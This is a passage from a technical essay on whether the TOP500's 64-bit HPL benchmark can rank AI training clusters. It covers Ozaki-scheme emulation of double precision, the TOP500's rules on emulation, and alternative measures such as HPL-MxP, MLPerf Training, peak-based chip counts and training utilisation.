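Switching the list to a lower precision once might not be enough. Since 2019, AI training has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit, and NVIDIA now sells chips for training with 4-bit numbers. A list that followed AI practice would have to change formats every few years, and results from before and after each change would not be directly comparable. The lower-precision formats are also less uniform. An international standard defines FP64, and it works the same way on LineShine as on El Capitan. But FP8 has two common versions, and the 4-bit formats that NVIDIA and AMD support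 differ in how numbers share scaling factors.

The TOP500 still serves people who need 64-bit arithmetic. Dongarra's slides list the main uses of leading supercomputers, including climate models, combustion, fusion, nuclear reactors and the upkeep of nuclear weapons.

A sceptic could reply that 64-bit speed hardly matters for this work because most scientific programs, like the HPCG benchmark, spend much of their time waiting for data. If so, chip designers could remove much of the 64-bit hardware and scientists would barely notice.

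To test that argument, we can compare how much arithmetic a program does on each byte with how much the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one. The chip's limit is

break-even point = peak FP64 speed ÷ memory bandwidth

A program's speed is limited by memory if it does fewer operations per byte than the chip's break-even point, and by arithmetic if it does more. AMD's MI355X can do 78.6 trillion 64-bit operations and fetch 8 trillion bytes each second, so its break-even point is about 10 operations per byte. The B300's is only about 0.16.

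Matsuoka gives the example of a stencil, a common calculation that updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours. It does about half an operation per byte of data. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 teraflop/s, but its 64-bit units can do only about 1.3. Memory used to limit the program's speed, but on the B300 arithmetic does, and the program runs at about a third of the speed that the memory would allow.

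Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks on AMD's MI350-series chips and found that most were limited by memory. They calculated that on newer chips with faster memory and slower 64-bit units, many would instead be limited by arithmetic: about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

The study comes from employees of AMD, which is preparing a chip with fast 64-bit hardware and so has an interest in the answer. Its results for the new chips are projections, and it counts each piece of code equally, regardless of how much time scientists spend running it. The result for Rubin may also be slightly too high, because the study assumes a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. NVIDIA more recently gave 19.2, which would leave more programs limited by memory. But the basic point is sound, because a program that was limited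 by memory on an old chip may not be on a new one. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, accepts that the B300 has this problem but disagrees about the remedy, arguing that emulation can replace most of the missing hardware.

These are reasons to keep measuring 64-bit speed on machines built for science, but they don't make it a suitable measure for a cluster that only trains AI models. The rule also hasn't led designers to keep 64-bit units in AI chips. NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit speed by 97% even though the TOP500 ranks machines by it. Most buyers of such chips never submit their machines to the list.

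Scientific centres can still influence designers by buying different chips. AMD's newest generation includes the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for science and government-backed AI projects. AMD expects the MI430X to be available in 2027 with 288 teraflop/s of FP64 in hardware, almost 58 times as much as the MI455X. It will go into Discovery, the next large machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and into two European systems, Alice Recoque and Herder. The TOP500's rule will favour those machines, because a cluster of MI455Xs would need about 58 times as many chips to match them on HPL, however useful it was for training AI.

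## Could emulated double precision save the rule?

Software can produce 64-bit results on a chip with very little 64-bit hardware by combining many low-precision operations. According to Matsuoka, emulation raises Rubin's advertised speed for 64-bit matrix multiplication from about 33 to 200 teraflop/s. If the TOP500 accepted emulated results, it could keep requiring 64-bit answers and still give AI chips a high score. Its current rules bar at least one kind of emulation.

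### Scheme I: slices

The usual technique for emulating double precision is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues first published in 2012. It applies only to matrix multiplication and comes in two versions.

Scheme I works like long multiplication. Suppose we want to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 but can only multiply two-digit numbers. We can split 1,234 into 12 and 34, and 5,678 into 56 and 78, and then add up four small products:

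12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

The last product, 34 × 78, makes up 0.04% of the answer, so we could skip it if we needed only three correct digits.

The software does the same with whole matrices. It splits each matrix into slices of 8-bit integers, the first holding the leading bits of every number, the second the next bits, and so on. The chip's low-precision units multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other, and the software scales the products and adds them up. According to Świrydowicz and colleagues, double precision requires seven or eight slices. Eight slices per matrix give 64 possible products, but the software can skip those too small to affect the result, which leaves about 36.

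### Scheme II: remainders

Scheme II, which Ozaki and two colleagues introduced in 2025, needs fewer products. The software first multiplies the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other by powers of two and rounds the results to whole numbers. It then replaces each whole number with its remainders after division by several small numbers, called moduli. The moduli must be coprime, meaning that no two share a factor other than 1.

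For example, one entry of a matrix product might be 12 × 9 + 7 × 11, which is 185. With the moduli 5, 7 and 9, the calculation is:

| Modulus | Remainders of 12 and 7 | Remainders of 9 and 11 | Sum of products | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 5 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 and 7 | 0 and 2 | 3 × 0 + 7 × 2 = 14 | 5 |

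The software now has to find the number that leaves remainders of 0, 3 and 5 when divided by 5, 7 and 9. The smallest multiple of 5 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 is 10. Adding 35 changes neither of those remainders, so the candidates are 10, 45, 80, 115, 150, 185 and so on. The first that leaves 5 when divided by 9 is 185, the correct answer, although none of the multiplications used a number larger than 7.

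The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that only one number from 0 to 314 fits, because 5 × 7 × 9 = 315. If the true answer had been 500, the method would also have given 185, which is 315 too low. The product of the moduli must therefore exceed the range of possible answers.

Double precision takes 15 or 16 moduli on 8-bit integer units. Multiplying two 53-bit whole numbers gives up to 106 bits, and summing thousands of such products adds about a dozen more. Each modulus is a little below 256 and contributes slightly less than 8 bits, so 15 of them cover about 118 bits. The chip does one matrix multiplication per modulus, 15 or 16 in all.

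In *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) adapted scheme II to 8-bit floating-point units. An FP8 number has at most four significant bits and can't hold every 8-bit remainder exactly, so this version needs more multiplications. Matsuoka's formula is three multiplications for each modulus plus one more, or 37 for 12 moduli.

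FP8 matters because NVIDIA has been cutting integer speed. *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for the B200 but only 250 trillion for Rubin. Dividing 250 trillion by 15 moduli gives about 17 teraflop/s, half of what Rubin's 64-bit units can do. NVIDIA's figure of 200 teraflop/s must therefore come from low-precision floating-point units, probably FP8.

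### Measured gains and costs

Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD timed scheme II on three GPUs. The table gives the speeds they measured for multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices.

| Chip | Native FP64 (teraflop/s) | Emulated with INT8, 16 moduli | Emulated with FP8, 12 moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | not tested |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 67 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 9 | 74 |

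The 67-fold gain on the GB300 is so large mainly because the chip's native double-precision speed is so low. With FP8 emulation, the GB300 is faster than the B200's native units, but only on matrices at least 8,192 numbers wide.

On small matrices, calculating remainders and rebuilding the answers takes more time than emulation saves. At a width of 1,024, 16-modulus emulation reached 17% of native speed on the MI355X and 29% on the B200. It first beat native arithmetic on both chips at a width of 4,096. For matrices that aren't square, the relevant size is the inner dimension, the number of products added to get each entry of the answer.

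This affects HPL, whose updates multiply a tall, narrow strip by a short, wide one. The inner dimension of that multiplication is the width of HPL's blocks, normally at most 256 numbers. An emulated run would probably need much wider blocks, which would leave more processes waiting while others factorise a panel.

Emulation also uses more memory. Two 40,960-by-40,960 matrices and their product occupy 37.5 gigabytes in FP64. Scheme II with 16 moduli needs another 83 gigabytes of working space, about tripling the total, and the FP8 version needs even more. The B200 ran out of memory at that size. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, objects that many scientific programs are already short of memory. In a reply reported by TechBriefly (2026), NVIDIA's Ernst acknowledged that emulation needs extra memory but said this should be compared with the memory used by the single operation,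 typically on matrices of a few gigabytes, and not by the whole application.

### The dispute over scientific programs

NVIDIA has committed to emulation and added it to cuBLAS, its main library for matrix arithmetic, in October 2025. According to Matsuoka, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, has also named emulation as its fallback for 64-bit work on AI hardware. AMD, however, is keeping fast 64-bit hardware in its MI430X. Świrydowicz and colleagues make the most detailed case against relying on emulation.

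Matsuoka argues that FP8 matrix units could do most of the matrix work in scientific computing. Matsuoka directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre and is not employed by a chip company, but two of the three inventors of scheme II work at that centre. The paper also includes corrections from reviewers at NVIDIA.

The argument starts from a list of common computational patterns, such as stencils and sparse matrices. If the software can turn each pattern into FP8 matrix multiplications, it can do the same for programs built from them. Memory speed limits most of these patterns, so the extra arithmetic adds no time as long as the chip finishes it while waiting for data. The software must keep the remainders on the chip, because sending them to memory and back would lengthen the wait.

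By Matsuoka's model, emulation could raise the B300's ceiling from about 1.3 to 135 teraflop/s, and Rubin's to 473. NVIDIA's published 200 is 42% of that ceiling. The model has several exceptions:

- Large dense matrix products would reach only about half of the ceiling, or roughly 235 teraflop/s on Rubin.
- Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations use, would take about five to seven times as long on the B300 as its memory would allow.
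- Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector would be faster on the native 64-bit units until programmers find a cheaper way to calculate the remainders.

The last exception is serious because this operation is central to many simulations and to the HPCG benchmark. Matsuoka's figures are also upper limits from a model, and measurements of the missing constants are planned for a later paper.

Świrydowicz and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Of the 11 applications and benchmarks they profiled, only one depended mainly on dense matrix multiplication. That one is presumably AMD's version of HPL, so HPL would be one of the few programs that emulation helps a great deal.

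They tested emulation only on separate matrix products, not in any of these programs, so the estimate of 10% rests on the profiles and on their choice of programs. The sample has no quantum chemistry programs, for example, although that field uses dense matrices heavily.

The AMD paper by Świrydowicz and colleagues looks at programs as they are now, while Matsuoka asks what programmers could achieve by rewriting them around matrix units. For a centre that has to run its existing programs next year, the AMD paper is the better guide, even though its authors have a stake in the answer. Matsuoka's claim could still be right for later software, but testing it requires measurements on complete applications.

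### Badly scaled matrices

The AMD team's accuracy results were more mixed than the team concluded. The team multiplied random matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17, and with enough moduli the emulated answers stayed close to the native ones throughout. Emulation also gave exactly the same answer on all three GPUs, while the native answers differed slightly between GPUs.

Emulation failed when the numbers within a matrix had very different sizes. The team multiplied each column of one random matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other by the same power, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 was unaffected, but the emulated answers lost accuracy even with modest scaling and were badly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34.

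Emulation can lose small numbers when one scaling factor must serve an entire row or column. Suppose the software multiplies the row (1,000, 0.001) by the column (0.001, 1,000). The correct answer is 1,000 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2. If the software has to store each entry as a whole multiple of 0.01, it stores 1,000 as 100,000 and rounds 0.001 to zero. Both products are then zero, so the software returns 0 instead of 2. FP64 avoids this because each number has its own exponent.

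Dongarra, a university researcher and one of the TOP500's compilers, reports the same weakness in the slicing method. He and his colleagues analyzed its errors and found that it can become "highly inaccurate" when entries differ vastly in size, even with many slices.

Software can guard against this. Matsuoka's design sends rows whose values span too wide a range to the native 64-bit units, and other researchers have proposed choosing the precision to suit the inputs. The AMD team tested fixed numbers of moduli without such safeguards. But the native units are slow on a chip like the B300, so a program with many badly scaled rows would lose much of the speed gained from emulation.

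Emulation can also mishandle special values, such as infinities and markers for undefined results. Ernst acknowledged gaps in NVIDIA's version but said the company had added methods to detect these values.

### What the TOP500 bans

The TOP500's rules exclude methods that "emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". This wording appears in the TOP500's 2026 call for participation and in an undated description of the benchmark.

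The date of this clause is unclear. The old TOP500 FAQ bars Strassen's method and requires 64-bit arithmetic but doesn't mention emulation, so the compilers probably added the clause later. They may have added it in the last few years, because most of the research on running the Ozaki scheme on GPUs' integer units dates from 2024 onwards.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers FP8 emulation. FP8 is a floating-point format, so a reader could take the clause by itself to ban only the integer version. On that reading, NVIDIA's shift from integer to floating-point units made the clause obsolete almost as soon as the TOP500's compilers wrote it.

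The rest of the rules seem to exclude emulation. The TOP500 states its required operation count in "double precision floating point operations", but an FP8 run would do nearly all of its arithmetic in 8 bits. Scheme II also needs some integer arithmetic to calculate the remainders and rebuild the answers, even when FP8 units do the multiplications.

A submitter could reply that each group of FP8 operations delivers one double-precision result and should count as one operation. The submitter could add that the compilers would not have needed a separate clause about integers if the operation count already ruled out every kind of emulation. That is a fair point about the wording, but the stricter reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because the TOP500 is meant to measure 64-bit arithmetic. The compilers have published no ruling on FP8, and they can refuse any entry at their discretion.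 They could settle the matter by deleting the words "using integer arithmetic".

### Why the residual test would not catch it

An emulated run would probably pass HPL's own check. HPL fills its matrix with random numbers of similar size, and partial pivoting keeps the multipliers at 1 or below, so the run should not produce the badly scaled matrices that break emulation. On random matrices, the AMD team found emulated products about as good as native ones. No published emulated HPL run confirms this, but NVIDIA would be unlikely to offer the option if the results failed the check.

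A user can break the TOP500's rule by changing one setting in NVIDIA's version of HPL. The setting controls emulation and is 0, or off, by default. A value of 1 selects scheme I, and 2 selects scheme II, which uses 15 moduli unless the user chooses another number. Both schemes currently use 8-bit integers.

The people who compile the TOP500 would notice blatant emulation, because the reported speed would exceed the machine's Rpeak. For example, a cluster of 100,000 B300s has an Rpeak of about 0.12 exaflop/s, so a score of several exaflop/s would reveal the emulation.

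Cheating would be harder to spot if the owner of a B200 cluster emulated only some of the multiplications, raising the score from 70% of Rpeak to 80%. That would look normal, since Dongarra's table for June 2026 shows JUPITER Booster, which also uses NVIDIA chips, at 82%.

The rule therefore depends on submitters reporting honestly how they ran the test. HPC Challenge, a related set of supercomputer benchmarks, requires submitters to disclose the name, version and supplier of every library they used. The TOP500 could copy this requirement, but the same version of a library can run with emulation on or off, so submitters would also need to provide their settings and the full log of the run.

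### What would happen if the TOP500 allowed it

To estimate the effect on the ranking, we again consider clusters of 100,000 chips and assume that HPL reaches 70% of the available speed. For emulation, the table uses the best 16-modulus INT8 or 12-modulus FP8 speed from the AMD tests above, and NVIDIA's figure of 200 teraflop/s for Rubin. The results are optimistic because emulation speeds up only the matrix multiplications in HPL.

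| 100,000 chips | HPL, native (exaflop/s) | HPL, emulated (exaflop/s) | Dense 8-bit peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 5.5 | 9.4 | 500 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 450 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 0.084 | 5.2 | 450 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2.3 | 14 | 1,750 |

The emulated scores follow the chips' AI performance much more closely. Rubin moves from below the B200 to first place, and the B300 cluster, which would not have made the top 25 on its native score, would beat LineShine. However, the order is still not right for AI. The B300 cluster is stronger for AI than the B200 cluster but would score 42% less, because the B200 has much faster integer units.

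The score would also depend more on software. On the same GB300, the AMD team measured 9 teraflop/s when emulating double precision with integers and 74 with FP8. Matsuoka thinks better software alone might double NVIDIA's figure for Rubin. Engineers already raise HPL scores by tuning, but they can't exceed the hardware's 64-bit peak, Rpeak. With emulation they could, so the list's compilers would lose one of their simplest checks on false results.

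Submitters could also trade accuracy for speed. The sample HPL run described earlier passed the residual test by a factor of about 8,000, so a submitter could give up roughly 12 bits of accuracy and still pass. That would save about three moduli out of 15. On the B200, cutting the moduli from 16 to 12 raised the measured speed from 127 to 161 teraflop/s. The TOP500 would have to set a minimum number of moduli or tighten the residual limit to stop submitters from cutting accuracy as far as the test allows.

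Owners of existing machines could also resubmit them with higher scores. A threefold rise for a B200 machine would equal about two years of growth at the list's historical pace, without any new hardware. The list's compilers could keep scores comparable over time by publishing native and emulated results in separate columns, but the list would then lose the single figure that makes it easy to use.

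Lockwood (2025), in *ISC'25 recap*, doubts that anyone will run HPL on a zettascale machine, which would be about 450 times as fast as LineShine, and expects something like HPL-MxP at best. An emulated HPL score would still be informative for scientific centres that buy AI chips and use emulation every day, but it would be a roundabout measure for AI clusters. On FP8 units, the chip would do 37 low-precision multiplications for each one that HPL counts, to reach an accuracy that training doesn't need. The score would mostly reflect low-precision speed, which a test could measure directly.

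## Which measure would suit an AI training cluster?

Supercomputing centres have a test of low-precision speed, HPL-MxP, but it solves equations rather than training a model. AI chip makers and cloud companies prefer MLPerf Training, which times the training of real models. Epoch AI calculates speed from the chips' specifications, without running a test. These measures can rank the same two clusters in a different order, largely because they treat number formats differently.

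### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP, formerly called HPL-AI, uses the shortcut that HPL's rules exclude: low-precision factorisation followed by repeated corrections, known as iterative refinement.

Suppose we want to solve 3x = 10 but can store ⅓ only as 0.3. Our first estimate of x is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the remaining error is 1, which we multiply by 0.3 to get a correction of 0.3. The new estimate, 3.3, leaves an error of 0.1, so the next correction is 0.03 and the estimate becomes 3.33. Each round adds a correct digit, even though we still store ⅓ as 0.3. In HPL-MxP, the low-precision factors L and U take the place of 0.3, and the program calculates the remaining error in 64 bits.

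Simple refinement can fail on matrices that magnify errors, so the recommended method is GMRES, the generalised minimal residual method, which keeps the earlier corrections and finds the combination of all of them that leaves the smallest error. A handful of rounds is usually enough, and a run that needs more than 50 is invalid. GMRES still depends on the rough factors, however. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) reports that some large test matrices needed over 700 rounds without them.

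The final answer must pass the same residual test as in HPL, with the same limit of 16. The score is

speed = (2/3 n³ + 3/2 n²) ÷ total seconds

This is almost exactly HPL's operation count. Refinement and any scaling needed to fit the numbers into a low-precision format add to the run time but not to the operation count. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that the result isn't a FLOP/s figure in the traditional sense, because different stages use different formats.

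The table gives HPL-MxP scores that TOP500 reported in June 2026, except for SoftBank's CHIE-4, whose score comes from TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe’s first exascale system* (2025).

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
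| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine leads on HPL but comes fourth on HPL-MxP, because it has no accelerators with fast low-precision units. It is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4 has just over 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. It came 17th on the TOP500 and fifth on HPL-MxP in November 2025, and SoftBank (2025) put the HPL-MxP result in its headline, calling it "AI computing performance".

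### What HPL-MxP leaves out

That description overstates how closely HPL-MxP resembles training. Training consists of many moderate-sized matrix multiplications mixed with other steps, and the chips have to exchange results throughout, whereas HPL-MxP works through one enormous matrix. HPL-MxP also needs less communication than HPL, because its matrix is built so that the program can skip pivoting, the search for the largest coefficient in each column.

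In *HPL MxP*, Lockwood argues that the score of a large run is essentially the speed of the chips' matrix units in whatever format the submitter picks. This is less true of small runs. SCC25's *HPL-MXP rules and validation*, written for a student contest, gives a sample result for eight GPUs and 258,048 equations. The factorisation ran at 2,494 teraflop/s, but the score was 435 teraflop/s. By the formula, the factorisation took about 4.6 seconds and the rest of the run about 22.

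Doubling the number of equations makes the factorisation take eight times as long, but each round of refinement only about four times as long. If the speeds and the number of rounds stayed the same, the score would rise by about 70% on the same hardware. As with HPL, a large memory therefore helps, and an owner who wanted a low score could get one by solving a small problem.

The choice of matrix also matters, because a large diagonal makes the answer easy to guess. HPL-AI's *Rules*, which still use the old name, require each diagonal entry to equal the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In the student contest's sample, the largest unknown is 0.00000780. If the off-diagonal entries lie between −1 and 1, as the printed figures suggest, the diagonal entries are about half of n, and dividing the largest entry of b by that gives 0.00000775. Dongarra and Luszczek now warn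 against scaling the diagonal by n in official runs, partly because it makes the solution predictable, and discuss harder matrices.

Those older rules also set no minimum precision. According to Lockwood, owners began submitting 8-bit results around November 2025, which roughly doubles the score for the same problem and final accuracy, and the organisers then required at least 16 bits. Dongarra and Luszczek had already given 16-bit floating point as the minimum that September, though elsewhere in the paper they describe the factorisation as "likely 16-bit or lower". Under the current rule, submitters can still choose among formats of 16 bits or more, but the 8-bit and 4-bit units to which chip designers now give most of their silicon can't raise a system's HPL-MxP score.

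### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, specifies the model, the data and the target. The score is the number of minutes the system takes, rather than a count of operations.

Entrants may choose their own number formats. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), the statements that accompany the June 2026 results, Cisco reports using FP8 on NVIDIA chips, and BF16 and the 4-bit format MXFP4 on AMD chips. If a format is too coarse, the model learns more slowly or never reaches the target, and the entrant loses time. So nobody has to decide how many 4-bit operations are worth one 16-bit operation.

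The test has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model by essentially the same method, so differences in time come from the hardware and the software that drives it. The open division allows other methods, and its results show why the closed division needs strict rules. HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, several times on a single rack of NVIDIA GB300 chips. The first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the program gradually increases the size of its corrections, cut this to 158 minutes. Using smaller batches of examples as well cut it to 50 minutes, nearly ten times as fast as the first run on the same hardware.

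Other entrants review each submission before publication. Submitters hand over their code and logs, and MLCommons uses reference runs to catch models that reach the target after suspiciously few examples. Companies must label later results that have not been through this process. NVIDIA (2026) labelled some faster times this way in November, when it announced them from reruns with newer software.

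The review covers the results but not companies' statements about them. In its June statement, ASUSTeK describes its Llama 2 result as inference (running a finished model) on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the test was for training, and the model has 70 billion parameters.

### Why MLPerf doesn't rank clusters

We can infer little about the size of the owner's cluster from an MLPerf time, because entrants choose how many chips to use. When KRAI, a British benchmarking company, tested Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI research machine, it used at most 64 of the machine's 5,448 chips. MLPerf also lets Google advertise chips without revealing how many it has. Google keeps its TPUs off the TOP500 but published ten MLPerf results in the November round, on its own Ironwood chips and on NVIDIA's (Google, 2026).

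In the same round, NVIDIA used 10,240 GB300 chips to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, faster than any other entrant. By peak 8-bit speed, those chips equal roughly 23,000 H100s, about 3% of the 760,000 that Epoch AI estimated for Meta's Prometheus site in May. A site can hold more than one cluster, so the share of the largest cluster may be higher, but the gap is still wide.

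Larger entries would also gain little, because the task doesn't grow with the machine. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on three different numbers of GB300s in the June round:

| Chips | Minutes | Chips × minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |

CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling", but four times as many chips were only 2.7 times as fast. Part of the loss comes from communication, and part usually comes from the larger batches that many chips need, because a model trained on larger batches tends to need more examples. A cluster of that size could still be efficient at a real task. HPL avoids this problem by letting submitters solve more equations on a larger machine.

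The runs are also much shorter than real training. The 8,192 chips worked for about 276 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the original model, on slower chips. A cluster that trains for months has to save its progress and recover from broken parts, and a two-minute test can't measure how well it does either. NVIDIA (2026) lists an even shorter result from June, 0.4 minutes for adapting Llama 2 70B, a smaller model, on 512 GB300s.

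MLCommons replaces the models in its tests as they go out of date. Two of the seven tests in the November 2026 round were not in the June round. One trains a model by reinforcement learning, and the other uses a new recommendation model. These changes keep the tests relevant but make a series like the TOP500's impossible. MLCommons also gives no overall score, so a ranking would need weights for the different tests.

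### AIPerf and HPC AI500

Two groups of Chinese researchers tried to combine realistic training with a single score that could rise with the size of the machine. AIPerf, published in 2020, has a computer search for good image classifiers. Each node designs and trains candidate networks, so a larger machine tries more of them. The score is the number of operations per second, calculated from the networks' structure.

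AIPerf's developers measured 56.1 trillion operations per second on 32 NVIDIA T4 chips and 194.5 quadrillion on 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, partly because nodes that train separate candidate models hardly need to communicate. A collection of poorly connected machines could therefore score well on AIPerf and still be unable to train one large model.

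HPC AI500, the ranking by Jiang and colleagues, trains a set model and reduces the score if the model misses its target quality:

score = operations per second × (achieved quality ÷ target quality)^k

The exponent k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 5, a model 1% short of the target would lose about 5% of its score. Mixed precision caused a loss of about 1% in the researchers' larger tests, but it also doubled the speed, so the less accurate run would still score much higher. The exponent would have to be about 69 to cancel a doubling of speed. MLPerf handles this better by giving no result to a run that misses the target.

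A Chinese ranking adopted AIPerf, but neither test has become a common reference internationally. Chip makers and cloud companies cite MLPerf, and supercomputing centres cite HPL-MxP. Engineers also have to adapt and tune a new test for every type of chip, which they will do only if enough people care about the score.

### Chip count times dense peak

A researcher can calculate a cluster's computing power from its chips' specifications, without engineers at the site or help from the owner. Epoch AI does this for its dataset of clusters, using each chip's highest dense peak in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format. Because the calculation involves no test, an owner can't lower the result by running one badly.

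But the combined peak doesn't measure how well the chips work together. It is the same for 100,000 chips whether they are tightly networked in one cluster or spread across unconnected servers. It also doesn't reflect cooling and power limits. KRAI compared Isambard-AI's GH200 chips with H200s, which have nearly the same peak 16-bit speed, and found that the same training task took 30–35% longer on the GH200s. KRAI thinks this is largely because the GH200s were drawing about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700.

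Epoch AI excludes the inflated speeds that vendors quote with sparsity. But it uses the fastest format available, so it can measure clusters of different ages in different formats. NVIDIA's older A100, for example, has no 8-bit floating-point units. It counts as 0.16 of an H100 measured in FP8 if we use its 16-bit speed of 312 teraflop/s, or 0.32 if we use its 8-bit integer speed.

H100-equivalents make figures easier to picture but don't show which number format was used. The table shows how many H100s each newer chip equals, using the dense peaks given earlier. The last column compares each chip's fastest format with the H100's fastest, FP8.

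| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By FP8 speed | By fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| AMD MI455X | 5.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |

A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips could therefore count as 400,000, 880,000 or nearly 1.8 million H100s, depending on the measure. The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speeds didn't matter until Rubin and the MI455X arrived in 2026, because both speeds give the same H100 equivalent for the B200, B300 and MI355X.

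MLPerf results show that peak speeds can be a poor guide to measured performance. In November 2026, NVIDIA compared Rubin with the GB300, which uses the B300 generation of GPUs, on all seven tests with equal numbers of chips. Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast, depending on the model. Its peak speed is about 3.9 times as high in FP8, 2.6 times in FP4 and 1.8 times in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin's software is new, and NVIDIA has already improved some of its times, so the gap between measured and peak gains may narrow. But the measured gain would probably still differ from model to model, which no single conversion factor can capture.

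### Training throughput and utilisation

Another option is to measure how many useful operations a cluster performs per second while it trains a model. Dividing this by the cluster's dense peak gives its utilisation:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × dense peak per chip)

Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these are for making the prediction and four are for working out the corrections to the model's parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 2.4 trillion operations per token.

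Meta reported in 2024 that it trained this model on up to 16,384 H100s at roughly 400 teraflop/s per chip, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per second. Each chip's 16-bit peak is 989 teraflop/s, so utilisation was about 40%. Meta's published values for different stages and cluster sizes ranged from 38% to 43%. Google reported 46% in 2022 for PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 TPUs. Pilz and colleagues' assumption of 40% fits these figures, but few developers publish utilisation for their largest models.

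A utilisation figure of 40% may not fit newer chips. If the DeepSeek-V3 training runs on Rubin and the GB300 both used mainly FP8, Rubin's utilisation was only about half the GB300's, because its peak was 3.9 times as high but it trained only 1.9 times as fast. An analyst who applied 40% to both clusters would overestimate Rubin's lead by a factor of two.

Utilisation also depends on which peak is used and which operations are counted. Meta's 400 teraflop/s is 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak but only 20% of its 8-bit peak, so there is no obvious peak to use for a run that mixes formats. Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, and counting the repeated work can raise the utilisation figure. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the useful operations 18-fold.

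A list could avoid most of this by publishing tokens per second on a standard model, along with the number format used. It would still need a check that the model was learning, because a submitter could otherwise pick a format so coarse that the training was worthless. MLPerf's quality target provides this check but ties the test to a fixed amount of training. The test could instead run for a fixed time and compare the model's progress with a reference run. The standard model and its batches would have to be large enough to keep a big cluster busy.

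### One figure per format

The table compares the candidates with HPL.

| Measure | What it measures | Number format | Ways to inflate it | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | Speed at solving dense equations | Fixed at 64 bits | Hidden emulation | TOP500 |
| HPL-MxP | Speed at solving them with a low-precision start | Free, with a minimum of 16 bits | An easy matrix, or fewer bits than allowed | Supercomputing centres |
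| MLPerf Training | Minutes to train a set model to a set quality | Free if the model reaches the target | Tuning the training settings | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Chip count × dense peak | Theoretical maximum speed | Chosen by the compiler | Sparse speeds, or chips that aren't in use | Epoch AI |
| Training throughput | Useful operations or tokens per second | Free | Counting repeated work, or a format too coarse to learn with | Model developers |

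The compilers of a list that reports operations per second must either fix the number format or let owners choose it. If they fix it, the list will become outdated. A list fixed at 16 bits would work for the H100 and the B300 but would already miss more than half of Rubin's gain in FP8 speed. Designers could also cut 16-bit units later, as NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit ones. If owners choose the format, the list stays current, but the figures may rise only because owners have switched to fewer bits. To correct for this, American export controls multiply speed by the number of bits, which assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one. MLPerf avoids the problem, but only because it doesn't report a figure for the size of the cluster.

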